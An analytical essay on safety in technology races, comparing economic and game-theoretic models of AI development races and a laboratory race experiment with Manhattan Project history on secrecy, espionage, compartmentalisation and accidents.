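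When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, developers act unsafely even though they would all be better off acting safely. Below 33%, they are better off acting unsafely, and above 78%, the danger is enough to make them careful. Han and colleagues report that the same pattern holds when setbacks also harm competitors. They also found that safe strategies do better in a long race, where the rewards along the way matter more than a distant prize.

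Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reached a similar result with a different model. Two firms continuously adjust their speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (full speed), each observing the other. Safety research advances separately at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Once either firm advances beyond what safety research can handle, but not before, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as it advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival advances.

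In the simplest version, the disaster has a constant rate, λ, whenever a firm is beyond the safe limit. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. That expression is the extra profit growth they get when both go at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety research, and it outweighs the danger.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain from a spell of safety.
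- In between, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Both firms prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case at 0.9, in a version where the danger grows with distance from the safe limit. A leader that slowed down until its rival caught up would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow if the rival then kept racing. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to tempt it to race.

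Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and so favours restraint, whereas in the two-team illustration a better technique made matters worse. The main difference is that the firms here can respond to each other. If one speeds up, the other can do the same, and this threat helps to deter both from racing, though it is weaker when firms can hide their progress. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related paper by the same economists, models firms that cannot restart after stopping. Firms facing a high risk in that model would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped.

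This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the firms count only their own lost profits, so a race that suits them may still leave everyone else worse off. Second, the firms in these models know how dangerous the technology is, and their restraint depends on judging that danger correctly. With the thresholds above, two firms that believed λ was 0.4 would race even if it was actually 1.2, a level at which they would have held back had they known it.

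### A disaster worse than losing

A government might regard human extinction as much worse than a rival's victory, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster is never worse than the most hated rival's success. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a catastrophe be as bad as a state believes it to be. They ask whether two self-interested states might both accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work.

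Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is ruinous for everyone, but a pausing state can win without this risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe loss is worth 0, and Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to C = 0.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, the formulas give two thresholds for C at the lower of the paper's two example levels of uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

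An uneven race can go differently from an even one. If one state leads by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has less reason to take risks because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes them.

This usefully corrects the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it supports a moratorium less strongly than the paper's title suggests. A state that pauses in this model can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to stopping. In the uneven example, the leader pauses and still has a 62% chance of finishing first. Two evenly matched states that both pause each win half the time. A state that stopped completely while its rival continued would expect to lose, and under a lasting moratorium neither would get the prize. The 15% figure is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues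 base on surveys of AI researchers that they acknowledge are very uncertain. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### A race in the laboratory

People do not always behave as models predict, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

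Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other. In each round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied companies shared it. The winner, or both companies in a tie, then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which a company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

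The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand, to predict their choices, and it did not. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference only just passed the usual test of significance. (A caption in the paper gives it the other way round, but the paper's regressions and discussion agree that higher risk went with less Unsafe play.)

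Even a 90% maximum risk did not deter people, perhaps because the rules made a small amount of risk extremely profitable, however high the maximum. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and faces a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned, people tended to match their opponents. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The researchers' preregistered statistical model gives a smaller effect, about 1.3 times, which falls just short of significance.

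The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

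The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to take more risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, points out that a company that finishes behind never faces the setback. A losing player could therefore choose Unsafe every round, collect the higher payments, and risk a setback only by catching up. Armstrong and colleagues make much the same assumption when they count only the winner's safety. In real development, however, a laboratory or test site can have a disastrous accident long before its programme finishes, or even if the programme never finishes.

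Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much risk competition itself adds. Measuring that would require a comparison group whose members developed the same technology without a rival. Earlier tournament experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come somewhat closer. Participants often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or the contest was nearer to winner-takes-all.

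## Does hiding progress from rivals make a race safer?

In the two-team race, the danger is greatest when the teams know they are nearly level. This suggests an argument for external secrecy, because developers who cannot see that a rival is close have less reason to abandon their precautions. Secrecy may also give the leader time to be careful by stopping the rival from copying its work. It may even stop the rival from starting, because few governments will spend heavily on a weapon they think is impossible.

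Secrecy among scientists is fragile, since one discoverer who disagrees can end it for everyone. According to Ord, Szilard tried in spring 1939 to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about the nuclear chain reaction. He met Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi in New York that March, and Fermi, who wanted to publish, gave way to the majority. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and published its key measurements on 22 April. German officials held their secret meeting on fission a week later, though the timing does not prove that the French paper prompted it.

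### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model under three conditions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, c. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams do not know even their own capability, perhaps because nobody can tell how hard the technology is to build.

Under private information, more capable teams take more precautions, because they are probably ahead already and have less to gain by skipping them. In a race between two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. The table gives the average risk of disaster from the paper's formulas, where μ is the highest capability a team can have.

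| Enmity (e) and range of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing a rival's capability can either raise or lower the risk. Suppose that e = 1, μ = 2 and both teams have a capability of 1.8. If they know they are level, disaster is certain. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk is 10%. Now suppose that the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the leader can see its lead of 0.8, it accepts a risk of only 20%. If it can't, it chooses a safety level of 0.45 and accepts a risk of 55%, because it fears that its rival is stronger.

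Hiding progress is safer when μ is high. If teams hide their progress, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, whereas if progress is public, the winner is reckless when the teams are close in capability. Doubling a large μ roughly halves the chance that the teams are close, but it cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter. Openness is safer when μ is low and the teams are less hostile. For example, if e is 0.5, hiding reduces the risk only when μ is above about 1.7.

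A race is always safest when governments know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own, but this is not a realistic aim for policy because a government learns something about its own abilities by running a programme. It can still hide its progress from rivals, so the choice is between private information, where each government knows only its own abilities, and public information, where each also knows its rivals' abilities. Neither of these is safer in every case.

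### When the leader may lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one of two states has a score that is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. As m rises without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

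Hiding progress from rivals makes a race safer only if the race is decisive, meaning that even a small lead is likely to win it. In the paper's main example, where e is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest lead guarantees victory, but much less reason if the result is largely luck, so their precautions increase quickly as m falls. When information is private, the winner tends to be some way ahead, so a little more luck changes its chances less and its precautions increase more slowly.

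Even in very decisive races, hiding progress may reduce risk only slightly. With the same values of e and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and secrecy is better near the end. This would be difficult to put into practice, because a state that has shown its rival that they are level cannot take that information back. Their model also takes the participants and what they know as given, so a state in the model cannot bluff, spy or decide to stay out. The model therefore does not address the argument that secrecy keeps rivals from starting.

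They use the missile gap to illustrate how hidden capabilities can make a state that thinks it is behind take more risk. But the American estimate of Soviet missiles was badly wrong, whereas states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities. The case therefore supports the claim that secrecy allows false alarms more than it supports the model's account of how states respond to them.

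Both models also give each developer only one decision, so neither side can reward or punish the other. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, secrecy made restraint harder to sustain. In one version, firms' new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. The longer that time, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Bova and colleagues similarly found that when firms know each other's capabilities, they would often gain from a wider range of pledges to share the prize. Secrecy therefore looks better when rivals could never reach an agreement than when they might.

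### Fermi's graphite and Turner's letter

The best-known case for wartime scientific secrecy involves graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his graphite results, and the Germans chose heavy water. That left them dependent on the Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

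The usual explanation is that German physicists mismeasured graphite. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested it in January 1941 and supposedly overlooked the neutrons absorbed by air between the blocks and by boron impurities inside them. If this is right, Fermi's silence was valuable, because his figures might have prompted the Germans to test graphite again.

Patrick Park and his team at Princeton dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). They found that American and German scientists were both using wrong figures for how carbon affects neutrons. According to the journal EPJ's summary of the research, *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, equally poor test results discouraged both Bothe and Fermi in January 1941. Later that year the Americans found a source of petroleum coke in Pennsylvania that contained exceptionally little boron,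 which let them make much purer graphite. German graphite came from coal and contained more boron. EPJ reports that Park's team therefore sees the German decision as a rational response to the materials available.

On this account, the obstacle was supply and probably cost. Ord notes that making graphite pure enough took sophisticated industrial processes, and that the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes of it. Fermi's figures would have been of limited use to a country without a suitable raw material, and the source of the Americans' material would have been a more valuable secret. Even on the usual account, it is unclear how much Fermi's silence achieved, because the Germans apparently missed the accurate Soviet result already in print.

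Plutonium is probably a better example. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft letter to a journal explaining how to make what we now call plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. The delay did not stop the Germans, who had the same idea by July. But the Soviets learned of plutonium's value for a bomb only in March 1943, through espionage.

It is uncertain whether Turner's letter would have helped the Soviets. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940, but the Soviets found the paper only after their spies had told them what to look for.

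### Fear of a hidden rival

German secrecy also made the Americans consider a new weapon. In late 1942, after building the first working reactor, Manhattan Project scientists began to wonder whether an enemy could use radioactive material from a reactor as a poison. They knew very little about the German programme and feared that Germany might have had a working reactor for years. Even without a bomb, it might have been storing enough material to contaminate Allied food supplies.

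By mid-1943 some of the leading scientists were frightened enough to start theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. According to Ord, they looked for isotopes that were easy to produce, highly radioactive and readily absorbed by the body, and considered how best to spread them. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use such a weapon.

The study did little harm because it remained theoretical, but it is a clear example of secrecy hiding weakness and making a rival more dangerous. Germany had no working reactor, and if the Americans had known this, they would have lost their main reason for the study.

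### Clues in what the Americans left out

Secrecy can itself reveal information. Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from scientific journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940, but that may be too early, because American scientists were only beginning to withhold results that year and the neptunium paper had just appeared. The Soviet Union did not expand its atomic work until 1942.

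A second clue came from the Smyth Report, the official account of the Manhattan Project, which the American government published within days of bombing Nagasaki. Groves wanted the report to make clear what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence before the second release. Soviet readers later compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion alerted them that the problem was important.

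Historians disagree about how much the rest of the report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it helped relatively little, because spies had already supplied much of the same information. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Soviet spies, cites the historian Michael Gordin's view that the report served as a guide and checklist for thousands of engineers and workers. Both could be right, because a government can share a published book with thousands of people more easily than it can share stolen documents.

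Groves concentrated on protecting the most advanced technical details, while his critics worried that a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong", at least for the late 1940s.

### The secret that a bomb was possible

Perhaps the most valuable thing a rival could learn was that an atomic bomb could work. Early estimates of the uranium-235 it would need varied enormously. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated 44 tons, or 13 if another material reflected escaping neutrons back into the uranium. The following year Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated a pound or two. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Costs were just as hard to predict. A British report of 1941 put the price of a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as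 much.

A government that stopped halfway would have spent a great deal and gained no weapon. Suppose a bomb is worth three times what the programme costs. A government that sees a 20% chance of success expects to get back only 60% of its money, so it stays out. It should start once it thinks the chance is above one in three. If it learns that a bomb certainly works, it has a clear reason to start, even if it learns nothing about how to build one.

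The United States could not keep this secret once it used the bomb. Truman revealed it when he announced the attack on Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme again. Hiding that a weapon is feasible can therefore delay a race, but a state that wants to frighten an enemy with the weapon has to reveal that it works.

### How much time the spies saved

By the time of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union knew a great deal about the American and British work. In September 1941, a spy in London passed on a summary of that year's British report, at about the time American scientists first saw it. In 1943, Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which they had wrongly ruled out. In all, spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

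Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are usually between one and two years. Ord attributes the two-year figure to Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the early news about plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without any spying. These are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, so they can't be checked directly.

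The thefts also weakened the American and British policy of buying up high-grade uranium ore. The two countries had bought most of the world's supply, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore that would have made separating uranium-235 slower and more expensive. But the poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Two spies had supplied the design independently, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not an American trick.

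The Soviet programme was much less secretive. Ord suggests this was because it was behind and had less to lose. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Moscow laboratory, a local child told him it was "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying makes technological races more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's lead and increases hostility. But a smaller lead makes the leader less careful only if the leader notices. The Americans mostly did not, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised them. Neither comparison of private and public information covers the situation that American secrecy had produced, in which the Soviets knew a great deal about the American programme but the Americans knew little about theirs.

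### Close rivals and distant ones

Ord argues that learning a rival is close typically speeds a race up, while learning it is far behind slows the race down. Before 1942, better information about Germany would probably have made the Americans hurry. After Germany decided that year against a full industrial effort to build a bomb, it might have led some American scientists to stop. But if the Germans had known in 1942 how seriously the Americans were pursuing a bomb, Ord thinks they would very likely have expanded their programme. The safest arrangement would have been for the Americans to learn about Germany while Germany learned nothing about them, but both sides in a race can't have that advantage.

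The average effect of openness therefore depends on how often rivals are close in capability and how strongly people fear progress they cannot see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with e = 1 and μ = 2, openness raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one. This happens in half of all races, and the added danger in those outweighs the benefit in the rest. There is no comparable figure for real programmes. Accurate news would have been reassuring in both of the American false alarms, but two such cases are not enough to estimate how often openness helps.

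## How did secrecy inside the programme affect safety?

Szilard and his colleagues agreed among themselves to keep their fission results out of the journals. This voluntary restraint quickly gave way to formal secrecy when the Manhattan Project began, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review in Physics Today of Wellerstein's history of the subject. General Groves strictly enforced compartmentalisation to prevent leaks, but it also affected who knew that a material was dangerous.

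### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves, an Army engineer rather than a physicist, alone knew about the whole project, so he was one of very few people who could have matched a hazard at one site with expertise at another.

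Groves had several reasons for the rule. One was to prevent espionage, though Shapin notes that during the war Groves worried more about careless leaks than about Soviet spies. He knew that some of his scientists had communist links but realised that harsh political tests would damage the project. Compartmentalisation let him employ these scientists while limiting what each could reveal. He also wanted people to concentrate on their own work, which the foundation sums up as "Stick to your knitting!" And the rule helped keep politicians away, because employees who did not know what they were building could not tell a congressman about it.

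Oppenheimer argued for an exception to internal secrecy at Los Alamos on grounds of progress, not safety, and the exception covered only the laboratory's leading scientists.

Richard Feynman, who was a junior physicist at Los Alamos, says in his recollections, *Los Alamos From Below*, that the Army had not told the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines what their numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

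Feynman attributes this ninefold increase in speed to the explanation, but he had also just replaced a manager who had neglected the team to play with the machines, and the team had learned to run two or three problems at once. Still, people who know what a number means can work out better ways to calculate it, and they are more likely to notice when it looks wrong.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. The people below them did not know what the work was for.

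At the time of his story, Oak Ridge had made only tiny amounts of uranium-235, but its staff were already practising the chemistry they would later use on larger amounts. They also kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

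As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would. He then asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them. In Feynman's telling, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

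The Army had considered the danger but misjudged it. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed (about 20 kilograms, according to Feynman) and believed the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. In water, Feynman says, a chain reaction needs less than a hundredth as much material. Such a reaction would have been much weaker than a bomb, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

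A weakness of any need-to-know rule is that somebody has to decide what each worker needs to know. At Oak Ridge, the officers who decided did not understand the hazard, and the physicists at Los Alamos who did understand it did not know how Oak Ridge was handling its uranium. Segrè discovered the problem by chance, when he went to Oak Ridge to sort out the measurements.

Oppenheimer sent Segrè a telegram telling him to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in one place, one for solutions and the other, led by Feynman, for boxes of dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed the boxes against the other side of the wall, in the next room.

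The remedies were fairly simple. Workers could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how it all worked. For example, a worker who knew only how many boxes a room could hold might obey that limit and still help to create a dangerous quantity across that room and the one next door.

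Oppenheimer had expected difficulties, so he had named the technical staff who must attend Feynman's meeting. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman now used the same threat to get permission to explain. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plants.

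A few months later, the engineers showed Feynman the blueprints for a new plant, which they had designed so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. Feynman could not read the symbols, so he pointed to one that he thought might be a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and admitted that he had found a flaw. They knew about the hazard by then, but they still benefited from an outsider's question.

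Most of these details come from Feynman himself, who was a gifted storyteller. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the local visitors' site Explore Oak Ridge, dates his mission to 1944 and places it at Y-12, the plant that separated uranium with electromagnets. Feynman believed the plant would have blown up if everyone had ignored the danger. His claim is hard to verify, and somebody else might have noticed the danger in time because there was so little uranium-235 at first.

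### The explosion in Philadelphia

Y-12 was one of several plants at Oak Ridge. In June 1944, Groves ordered another, which would use a process called liquid thermal diffusion. Liquid uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine, circulated in the narrow gap between a hot steam pipe and a cooler pipe around it. The lighter uranium tended to collect on the hot side. The Navy had developed the process and was testing it at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

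Groves wanted the Oak Ridge plant in 90 days. According to *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 2* (2014), from Y-12's series on the site's history, he is said to have cut the deadline to 80 when the contractor protested that 90 was impossible.

In late August, an officer at Oak Ridge asked ten soldiers with technical training to volunteer for a special job. Y-12's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013), the first part of the same account, reports that he told them little except that the job would be very dangerous, involved an untried process and would help to win the war. Anyone unwilling could leave the room, but nobody left, and the Army sent all ten to Philadelphia.

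On 2 September one of them, Arnold Kramish, went with two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, to repair a clogged tube. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* describes Bragg and Meigs kneeling on the floor and heating it with a Bunsen burner. The tube exploded, and the uranium hexafluoride mixed with escaping steam to form hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely corrosive. Bragg and Meigs died within minutes, and Kramish nearly died. Two soldiers just outside the room were also critically injured, and one of them, John Hoffman, dragged the victims out. (A newspaper article quoted by Y-12 has a cylinder of gas exploding rather than a tube, so the exact cause is uncertain.)

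Groves immediately concealed what had happened. The press release carried only the title "Explosion at Navy Yard", and even the Philadelphia coroner did not learn what had killed the two men. Nobody told the firemen who responded, or the sailors on the USS *Wisconsin*, a battleship moored within 200 yards, that they had been exposed to a cloud of uranium hexafluoride. The compound was toxic, though not very radioactive, and a doctor treating one of them later would have had no reason to ask about it.

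Secrecy mainly affected what other people could learn from the explosion. The project's own engineers could learn something, because Meigs's employer, H. K. Ferguson, was also building the Oak Ridge plant. But that plant began operating only two weeks after the accident, which left little time to change it. The press release did not name the chemical, so fire brigades, doctors and chemical manufacturers learned nothing from it. Nothing in these accounts shows that secrecy caused the explosion. The process had only recently left the laboratory, and the men were heating a blocked tube to try to fix it.

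The concealment lasted much longer than the war. The Army gave Hoffman a medal but did not let him tell anyone about the citation until 1946. Kramish described the accident in the *Washington Post* in 1991, and the Navy honoured Bragg in 1993, after his parents had died.

### Fallout from Trinity

The soldiers sent to Philadelphia at least knew that their work was dangerous and had a chance to refuse it, unlike the people living around the Trinity site. The Army did not warn these residents about the test in July 1945, and afterwards it said the blast was an accident at an ammunition store. Because the residents were outside the project, this failure came from keeping the project secret from the public more than from compartmentalisation within it.

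Before the test, James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, travelled to Oak Ridge to see Groves, the head of the project. He warned Groves that fallout was possible, but the people downwind did not receive the warning.

Survey teams measured radiation after the explosion, but their records are sparse, and the United States had no national network for monitoring fallout until the 1950s. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues therefore used a computer model to estimate where the fallout went (*Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, 2023). They started with a radioactive cloud of the size recorded for the test and assumed a range of particle sizes. They used hourly estimates of the weather in July 1945 to calculate where the wind carried the particles over the next ten days and where they settled or fell with rain.

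The cloud first travelled north-east across New Mexico. Within two days, fallout had spread across the central United States, and within ten it had reached 46 states, every mainland state except Washington and Oregon. Philippe and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten slightly different versions of the weather. Fallout reached 46 states in six of them and 45 in the other four.

They tested the same method on 31 later explosions in Nevada that, like Trinity, were on towers. Their estimates of radioactive iodine on the ground were within a factor of ten of the National Cancer Institute's for 97% of county comparisons, and within a factor of two for 59%. The model is therefore fairly reliable for the overall pattern but much less so for any particular place. Cardboard made in Indiana and Iowa in 1945 and used to package X-ray film turned out to be radioactive, which is some physical evidence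 of how far the Trinity fallout travelled.

The figure of 46 states can mislead because it includes every state where any fallout landed, however little. Estimated fallout was highest at the test site, at about 400 billion becquerels per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). That is a sixth of the highest total in Nevada, where 93 explosions contributed. These figures measure fallout on the ground, not the radiation people received. A person's dose depends on which radioactive substances landed nearby, how long the person spent outdoors, and what they ate and drank. The map therefore shows how many people had an interest in the decision without showing how many it harmed.

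People living nearby did not know about the test, so they could not leave for a few days, keep their children indoors or demand a more remote site. Their representatives could hardly object for them, since almost nobody in Congress knew about the bomb. The project's scientists also judged among themselves the risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere, a possible danger to everyone on Earth.

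### Replies in defence of the rule

In Groves's defence, the Army relaxed compartmentalisation once it understood the danger. It let Segrè visit Oak Ridge, and the colonel needed only five minutes to decide that Feynman could explain the physics. This is good evidence that the rule was less rigid than it looked on paper. But these exceptions required an eminent physicist who would not accept a refusal, and then a threat from Oppenheimer. An Oak Ridge worker who noticed something odd could not have telephoned Los Alamos to ask about it. This flexibility also did not help the people near Trinity, because Groves had already heard the warning.

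The military need for secrecy was also real. Ord finds that German and Japanese spies seem to have accomplished little, although the evidence is thin and compartmentalisation may not deserve the credit. The Soviet successes partly support Groves's case for compartmentalisation, because two of the most valuable spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were physicists at Los Alamos, where discussion was freest. But compartmentalisation did not keep out George Koval, another Soviet agent Ord lists. From 1944 he worked as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, dealing with hazards that most of his fellow workers knew nothing about.

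The facts that Oak Ridge needed were hardly secret from Germany. German physicists were trying to build reactors with heavy water because it slows neutrons. Telling the plant's supervisors about slow neutrons might have led more of them to guess that they were working on a bomb, which was a drawback, but it would have taught German scientists almost nothing.

Silence was easier to justify before the Trinity test, because a public warning might have revealed the bomb three weeks before Hiroshima and lost the advantage of surprise. That reason no longer applied after Truman announced the bomb on 6 August. According to Slate's *A new chilling secret about the Manhattan Project* (2023), declassified documents show that Groves went on to mislead Congress and the public about the effects of radiation, at first out of ignorance and eventually on purpose. The article is about radiation in general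 rather than the people near Trinity, but it suggests that secrecy can continue after the military need for it has ended, to protect a programme's reputation.

Sharing knowledge was not enough to keep people safe. Scientists at Los Alamos understood chain reactions better than anyone else, but two of them died from experiments with the same piece of plutonium. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a brick onto an assembly that was already close to a chain reaction. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the plutonium when the screwdriver slipped. Seven other people were in the room. Both men knew the hazard, and Slotin's colleagues knew how Daghlian had died, but the laboratory did not make its scientists run such experiments by remote control, from about a quarter of a mile away, until after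 Slotin's death.

Szilard, who had done much to promote secrecy among scientists, came to believe that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb. If he was right, freer discussion would have improved both speed and safety, and the only argument for compartmentalisation would be the risk of leaks. Feynman's calculating team fits this view, and so does thermal diffusion. Gosling reports that Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research into it until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Y-12 credits the resulting plant with shortening the war by about three weeks.

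Neither example is conclusive. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the project, so Groves's rule was not the only barrier. The project's scientific committee had also examined the Navy's process in early 1943 and rejected it, partly because a plant large enough to make bomb-grade uranium would have taken 600 days to reach full working order. The committee knew about the process but underrated its value as a first step. By other estimates, the process eventually saved only about a week. Most of the project's money and labour went into building enormous plants, and freer conversation among scientists could have sped up that work only to a limited extent.

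## How did the Manhattan Project judge the risk of igniting the atmosphere?

In the second week of July 1942, according to HistoryNet, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to design an atomic bomb. They soon became interested in a more powerful weapon, now called the hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused, or joined together, and released still more energy. Edward Teller then asked whether the same heat could make nuclei in the air fuse too.

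If an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a single test might kill everyone on Earth. The project's physicists correctly concluded that it could not, but they did so in secret, and most of what they wrote about the risk before the first test has never been made public.

### Teller's question

In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan published a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, one of about eight people at the seminar, described what happened next. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could fuse to form oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, and so on around the world. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and took a train east to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan.

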